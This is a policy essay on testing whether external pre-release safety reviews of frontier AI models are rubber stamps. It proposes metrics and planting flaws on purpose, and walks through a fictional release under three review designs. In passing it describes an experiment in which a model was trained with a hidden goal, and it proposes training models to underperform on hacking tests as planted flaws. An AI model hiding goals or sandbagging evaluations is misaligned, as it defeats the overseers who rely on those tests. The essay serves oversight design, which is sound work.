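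A list of final decisions can hide the changes an AI review caused. SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra led OpenAI to replace a weak variant, but such a list would show only one release and no refusals.

There are also too few reviews to judge a body by how often it refuses a release. Suppose a body has completed 40 reviews without a refusal. If its long-run refusal rate is *r*, the chance of that record is (1 − *r*)⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 7%. The record is therefore compatible with a body that never refuses and with one that refuses one release in 14. Five developers that each release a flagship every 49 days would produce about 37 reviews a year, so even this weak evidence would take more than a year to collect.

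A few refusals don't prove that a review is more than a rubber stamp either. Europe's 2010 bank stress test failed seven banks but passed two that soon needed rescuing. If outsiders judged an AI oversight body by its refusals, it could satisfy them by blocking one unimportant product a year.

### Checking the body's ordinary work

Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop anything. To count these changes, an oversight body has to know what the developer would have done without the challenge. The developer could hand over its release plan on the first day of the review, including the launch date, the safeguards and the groups of users who will get access. At the end, the body would compare the plan with the actual release, match each difference to a numbered finding and test the fix. If this had been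 done for GPT-5.6, readers would have had a list of the changes instead of the phrase "many changes".

Reviewers should also record their reasons before the decision. Before testing starts, each reviewer could write down which results would lead them to recommend release, delay or refusal, and give a dated copy to someone outside the body. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that if a real challenge is recorded only after the decision, the record shows that people heard the objection but not that it could have changed anything. A few times a year, the body can also give an outside expert the evidence from several old cases, without the conclusions, and ask for a recommendation on each. If the expert often disagrees with the body's decisions, the body may be basing them on something other than the recorded evidence.

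Dissent is easiest to measure if reviewers submit their views in writing before they discuss them. The body can then publish the split and the minority's reasons, as happened when the FDA's advisers voted publicly on Aduhelm. Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep challengers' names confidential so that junior staff can object safely. Suppose each of five reviewers independently disagrees with the others in one hard case out of ten. All five would agree in 59% of hard cases, but the chance of 20 unanimous cases in a row would be about one in 38,000. Real reviewers read the same evidence and influence each other, so they will agree more often than this, but a long unanimous run on difficult models would still need explaining.

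Requests for more time directly test whether evidence can change a launch date. For each request, the body should publish how many days the reviewers asked for, which experiment they wanted the time for, and how many days they got. It should also list the planned tests that reviewers dropped for lack of time. For example, this log would include the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo Research never ran.

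Finally, the body can check its findings against later events. For example, reviewers might give a 20% chance that someone will publish a universal jailbreak within 30 days of release. Across many forecasts made at 20%, the predicted event should happen about a fifth of the time. The body could also copy Carpenter's method and compare reviews that ended on the last possible day with the rest. But it would need about 140 reviews in each group to reliably tell a 15% rate of later problems from a 5% rate, which would take seven and a half years at 37 reviews a year. A version of the "holding tank" would give faster results. The body would pick a few finished reviews at random, give another team four more weeks with each model, and publish how often the longer review reached a different answer.

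### Planting flaws on purpose

Planting flaws is a quicker way to find out whether reviewers catch them. Airports test their security screeners this way. In 2015, undercover US investigators reportedly got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Counting confiscated items would not have revealed that failure rate.

Researchers have already tested AI reviewers by planting a flaw. In March 2025, an Anthropic-led group described training a model to have a hidden goal and asking four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model much as a customer would, failed. One planted flaw and four teams are weak evidence about reviewers in general, but the result suggests that planted flaws can expose a lack of access as well as a lack of skill.

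An oversight body would need a small group, separate from its reviewers, to prepare the flaws. The group might switch off the safeguards for one kind of biology request, train a model to underperform on hacking tests, or replace a benchmark score in the developer's report with one from an older model. Someone outside the body and the developer would hold a sealed list of the flaws. To avoid releasing a sabotaged model, the group should alter only copies of models that are already out. In a live review, it should plant flaws only in documents, and correct them before the decision. The reviewers should know that the group plants flaws, but not when.

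The table shows how likely a body is to miss every planted flaw, depending on the share of such flaws it really catches.

| Share it catches on average | Misses all of 3 | Misses all of 5 | Misses all of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

A review body that catches half of planted flaws has only about a 3% chance of missing five in a row. A body that misses all five is therefore very unlikely to be catching half, and those five flaws can reveal more about it than 40 approvals. This calculation assumes the flaws are independent. Five disabled biology filters would be close to a single test, because a team that overlooks one will probably overlook them all.

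Middling results are harder to interpret. If reviewers catch three of five planted flaws, their true detection rate could be from about 15% to 95%. If they catch 12 of 20, the range narrows to about 36% to 81%. The results also give a rough estimate of how many flaws the reviewers miss in real models. If they catch half of the planted flaws and report six real ones, about six more real flaws probably remain, provided the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones.

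A body can find a flaw and approve the release anyway, so its decisions need testing too. The group can give the people who decide two versions of an invented case, months apart and with the names changed, with a serious finding in only one of them. If the panel makes the same decision both times, it meets the definition of a rubber stamp. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly want someone independent to watch a developer use or test its power to stop a system, or the developer to admit that neither has happened.

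### How to game each test

Reviewers and developers will adapt to any measure that affects their reputation. The table lists the most likely tricks and a way to make each one harder.

| Test | How someone could game it | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Changes due to the review | The developer leaves an easy flaw in place so that it can fix it during the review | Count only changes that address a stated danger, and report their severity |
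| Reasons recorded beforehand | Reviewers use wording vague enough to fit any result | Require a test, a score and the decision that would follow |
| Published dissent | The body appoints one permanent objector, or avoids appointing likely critics | Publish how the split varies between cases, and let several institutions appoint members |
| More time granted | Reviewers stop asking because they expect a refusal | Publish dropped tests alongside requests |
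| Findings confirmed later | Reviewers make safe or vague forecasts, or the developer reports fewer incidents | Have outsiders choose the questions and judge the outcomes |
| Planted flaws | Someone tips off the reviewers or plants only obvious flaws | Keep the list outside the body, and ask former attackers or rival teams to design some of the flaws |

The oversight body also needs to be careful about how it confirms findings, because a good warning can prevent the event it predicts. If reviewers report a jailbreak and the developer blocks it, nobody will see it used. The body should record the finding as confirmed when a second team reproduces it on the unfixed version, without waiting for an attack.

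A body with few staff could start with the release plan and the log of dropped tests, which take almost no work. Planted flaws take more work, but they are the hardest check to pass with paperwork. With five teams covering five developers, the reviewers would have time between releases for a planted flaw every month or two.

### Who controls the review

The terms of a review suggest where to start testing whether it is a rubber stamp. A developer can get a review that causes it no trouble, without corrupting anyone, if it picks the reviewer, sets the deadline, controls publication and can ignore the result. These terms are only warning signs, since METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic even though it was reviewing at Anthropic's invitation.

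If the developer picks the reviewer, it may not invite a tough one back. An oversight body could keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign them at random, as patent supervisors do with applications. Few people specialize in biological risk, so fixed contracts covering several releases may work better for those reviews.

A developer's control over the deadline is harder to spot, because the developer can offer a generous window and then deliver the final model partway through it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The agreement should start the review period when the final version arrives, so that a late delivery delays the launch instead of shortening the review. Adding staff also helps. In 2008, Carpenter and colleagues argued for "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", as quoted in Psychiatric Times.

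If the developer controls publication, readers can't tell whether a favorable report was edited. OpenAI's right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol was a warning sign even though METR changed nothing. Reviewers should at least be free to disclose which tests they dropped and whether anyone removed material. The same applies to an oversight body that controls its own record, as the FDA does with its rejection letters.

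A developer that can ignore a review's result can invite the toughest evaluators, give them a month, publish every word they write, and still launch on the planned date. A review body without the legal power to stop releases can still ask the developer to sign a contract that requires a written answer to each serious finding before launch, with the name of the executive who accepted the risk. An answer might take an afternoon to write, and if the finding later proves right, everyone will know who overrode it.

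## One release taken through the three designs

An executive can write an answer to a serious finding in an afternoon, but only if the schedule leaves time for it. The case below shows how quickly a 30-day schedule fills up. Its developer, models, test scores and staffing figures are all fictional.

An American developer plans to launch a new flagship model on Tuesday, May 4, 2027. It can give outsiders access from Monday, April 5, which makes 30 calendar days counting both dates. It also plans a smaller update for June 15, six weeks after the launch.

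The 30 days include launch day, so reviewers have 21 business days before the launch. A 20-business-day evaluation, the length suggested in Europe's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), would end on Friday, April 30. That would leave only Monday, May 3, for the reviewers to present their findings, the developer to reply, and someone to decide, with no time to test a fix.

The same eight testers work under every design, so any difference in the results comes from the design. Each has a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field, both among the qualifications the Code suggests. The example also assumes that a team is free on April 5. A body that covered five developers would need four or five teams for this to be true.

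### The launch and the update without surprises

| | Standing committee | Pre-authorization | Rapid response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access begins | April 5 | April 5 | May 4, at launch |
| Who tests | The committee's staff | The body's staff, using pass marks from January | An on-call team, while the developer reports weekly incident counts |
| When external stakeholders see findings | April 30, as a summary for members from hospitals and banks | After the decision | When the body announces a signal, or in June |
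| When the developer replies | May 3 | May 10 | Within two days of a signal |
| Who decides | The developer, after the committee's advice | The body, by applying the conditions | The developer before launch, the body afterwards |
| If the work is unfinished | The advice lists the missing tests, and the launch can go ahead | The body withholds clearance | Testing continues while people use the model |

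The 12-member committee can only advise, like Europe's drug safety committee. Its members from hospitals and banks get the findings on Friday and vote on Monday, so they have only the weekend to consult anyone. A summary halfway through the review would give them a better chance to change something.

Pre-authorization starts with a five-day check. Under the January agreement, a model passes if it scores less than 5 points above the last fully reviewed model on a test of hacking ability. The new flagship scores 44 and that model scored 30, so the flagship fails the check on April 9, as a much stronger model should. A full review then runs from April 12 to May 7. The developer replies on May 10 and can launch on May 11, a week late. It could have avoided the delay, because its own tests had already shown that the flagship wouldn't qualify.

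With rapid response, the flagship launches on time. The testers start that day and finish 20 business days later, on June 1.

The update shows the advantage of agreeing on conditions in advance. A committee with no separate rule for small changes would need the update's final version by May 14, only ten days after the flagship's launch. Under pre-authorization, the developer can deliver it on June 7. The update scores 46, passes the five-day check and launches on June 15. The check compares it with the flagship so that a series of small rises can't add up unnoticed. Under rapid response, the update again launches first, which starts another four-week review.

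### A discovery on day 18

On Thursday, April 22, the testers' 14th business day, one of them finds that the flagship can take over a control system that many hospitals use for ventilation. It succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts, while the developer's previous model fails all 10. If the two models were equally capable, the chance of all six successes coming from the flagship would be about 1 in 185. None of the planned tests covers such systems.

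The testers need two business days to confirm the finding. The developer then needs five to build a filter, and the testers need three to check it. If the work starts the next morning, it finishes on May 6, two days after the planned launch.

The standing committee can hold an emergency call on April 23. Its hospital member can find out how many hospitals use the system and how long they would need to secure it, which the testers probably don't know. On May 3 the committee recommends waiting. The developer may agree, or it may launch the next day with an untested filter.

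Under pre-authorization, the finding doesn't breach any of the pass marks. If the agreement sets no other conditions, the body has to clear a model it knows to be dangerous. But if the agreement treats a new ability as grounds for a hold, as the FDA's rule for patient alarms does, the body can insist on the filter. The full review runs until May 7 anyway, so adding the filter doesn't delay the launch further.

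With rapid response, no outsider has the model on April 22. Unless the developer discovers the ability first, the testers find it after the same 14 business days of work, on May 21. By then the public has had the model for 18 days. The body can limit the affected features to vetted users that day, but it would have to renew a ten-day limit because the fix isn't ready until June 7.

The table compares the designs. It counts days from the start of access, and its staffing figures exclude the extra work the discovery causes.

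| | Standing committee | Pre-authorization | Rapid response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to a decision | 29 for the flagship, 32 for the update | 36 for the flagship, 8 for the update | No decision before launch; same day after a signal |
| What outsiders can influence | The advice on this model, late in the review | The conditions, months earlier | Little before launch; afterwards they can report harm |
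| Power to delay | Advice only | Strong if a model fails a condition | None before launch, strong afterwards |
| Reviewers' time for both releases | 368 person-days | 240 person-days, plus drafting the conditions | 320 person-days, plus staff on call |
| Most likely failure | The developer ignores the advice | No condition covers the danger | Harm occurs before anyone detects a signal |

### Combining them

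The three designs' weaknesses differ enough that each design can make up for what the others lack. In the combined version, the developer signs a contract with an oversight body that has a standing panel and permanent testers. Small updates get the five-day check, and large gains in ability get a full review. The developer can't launch until every agreed test is complete, and the body can limit or pause the model after release.

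Reserving full reviews for large gains has a precedent in AISI's first year, when it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. Charnock and colleagues would also vary the depth of access. For a minor update, they suggest that evaluators may only need to query the model and see its outputs. For a significant jump in capability, evaluators would also see some of the model's internal workings and could retrain it on their own data. Full access to the internals might suit cases where the release decision depends on the results, as it does for this flagship. But deeper access takes longer to use, so granting it for only a week would waste much of it.

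In the hypothetical case, the developer declares on April 5 that the flagship needs a full review, which saves the week lost under pre-authorization. The panel gets a first summary on April 19 and adds the hospital test to the agreed set during its emergency call on April 23. The testers finish on May 6. The developer replies and the panel decides on May 7. The flagship launches on Monday, May 10, six days late. The hospital test becomes part of the check for the update, which still launches on June 15.

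The two reviews take a total of 224 person-days, plus the time spent on the discovery. The testers also have four weeks between the reviews to write new tests and face one or two planted flaws. The developer could probably have kept its May 4 date by providing an early version on March 22, which would have given the testers ten more business days.

Some parts of this design have much better support than others.

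| Choice | Evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Standing panel | Europe's drug safety committee gave governments a usable answer on AstraZeneca's vaccine within eight days | The number of members, and seats for hospitals and banks |
| Five-day check for small updates | Flu vaccines and medical devices use similar arrangements | Five days, and the limit of 5 points |
| Full review for large gains | Evaluators report that short windows allow only shallow tests | Exactly 20 business days; nobody has compared review lengths directly |
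| No launch while tests are incomplete | Patent examiners with less time approve more; the evidence on drug deadlines is disputed | Applying this to AI, and the limit on how long a hold can last |
| Power to pause afterwards | Vaccine monitoring found harms that trials had missed | A ten-day limit, and what counts as a signal |

### When time runs out

Every review needs a rule for what happens if the launch date arrives before the results. At present, the developer usually releases the model anyway. Europe's Code of Practice similarly allows a shortage of reviewers to lead to less review. A developer that searches early for qualified outside evaluators and fails to appoint any can go ahead without them. It only has to take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

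A default of no release avoids this and gives the developer a reason to deliver its final version on time, because a late delivery would cost it sales.

The cost of waiting is often modest, because customers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a week's delay costs the developer and its customers $20 million, and a serious incident would cost $1 billion. Waiting is worthwhile if the missing test has more than a 2% chance of preventing such an incident. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, but after the discovery on day 18 it is hard to argue that it's below 2%. The chance may well be below 2% for a routine test that every earlier model has passed easily, and such a test probably shouldn't be on the agreed list.

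If the default is no release, reviewers could block a model simply by working slowly. The hold should therefore last at most ten working days, in this case until May 18, if the developer has delivered everything on time. The panel would then have to clear the model or refuse it and publish the reasons. If it did neither, the developer could release the model to vetted users only. Downloadable weights would still stay unpublished until the tests were complete, because no one can recall them.

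Ten days is a judgment call, and a body with little experience might reasonably choose five or fifteen. The choice of default has better support, because a reviewer with a week to find a reason against a release is in much the same position as a rushed patent examiner.

### Cost and leaks

Reviewing about 37 flagships a year from five developers, with one small update each, would take about 8,300 person-days. At $1,500 a day, that is roughly $12 million before computing costs. The industry can afford this, since it is a small fraction of what Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend on evaluation. Finding qualified people is harder than finding the money, especially in biology, and a new body may have to begin with two or three developers.

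Developers also have to assign staff to supervise the access and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues recommend a single liaison for each evaluation and standard terms, so nobody has to negotiate from scratch. This work would burden small companies most, and the body could charge them less.

Leaks are a more serious objection, because a stolen model is a danger in itself. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk from outside access, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen passwords, and access that continues after the work has ended. The paper's severity ratings are indicative and come largely from expert workshops, so they don't show how often leaks happen. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project.

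The best reply is to give each person only the access they need. Hurel and colleagues recommend this, and they also recommend that access expire on a set date. In the hypothetical case, the testers would examine the model's internals on the developer's premises, and their accounts would close when the review ends on May 7. The hospital member would learn which control system is vulnerable and how urgent the problem is, but not how the attack works. These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it, and would slow the testers down a little.

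Secrets can also leak to the developer, which can record the testers' questions and train its next model to answer them. The Code of Practice bars developers from storing or analyzing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without permission, and the contract should include the same rule.

### Delayed benefits and rivals who stay out

A hold keeps a better model from people who could use it, including hospital security teams that want to find weaknesses in their own systems. During the hold, the oversight body could let the developer give vetted defenders early access.

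*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research group GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Data protection rules appear to have been the main regulatory cause, and there was no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any of them.

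That is only mildly reassuring about outside reviews. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models weren't yet enforceable during the period, and a review that delayed a launch everywhere at once wouldn't show up in a comparison with the US. A better reply to the objection is that the combined design delayed the flagship by six days, for a stated reason, and didn't delay the update at all. The objection would be much stronger if ordinary updates started being delayed too.

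Rivals who don't take part are the hardest problem. A developer that waits six days may lose customers to one that has no reviewers, and a dangerous ability may reach the public anyway through the rival's model. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed the September accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. But the accord is voluntary. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers should have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Such a law would remove much of the disadvantage against domestic rivals, provided it also required developers to wait for the results.

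Voluntary practices can spread as well. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks people who join the company because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, but he is describing his own company's influence and gives no figures. Customers could probably do more to spread such practices if, for example, hospitals and banks bought only models that had completed a review.

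American laws and contracts don't bind foreign rivals. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is far too short for the US to do this alone. This is a strong argument against relying on a domestic slowdown, but it hardly applies to a six-day hold on one launch. The developer can keep training its next model while it waits, so it loses some sales but very little of its technical lead.
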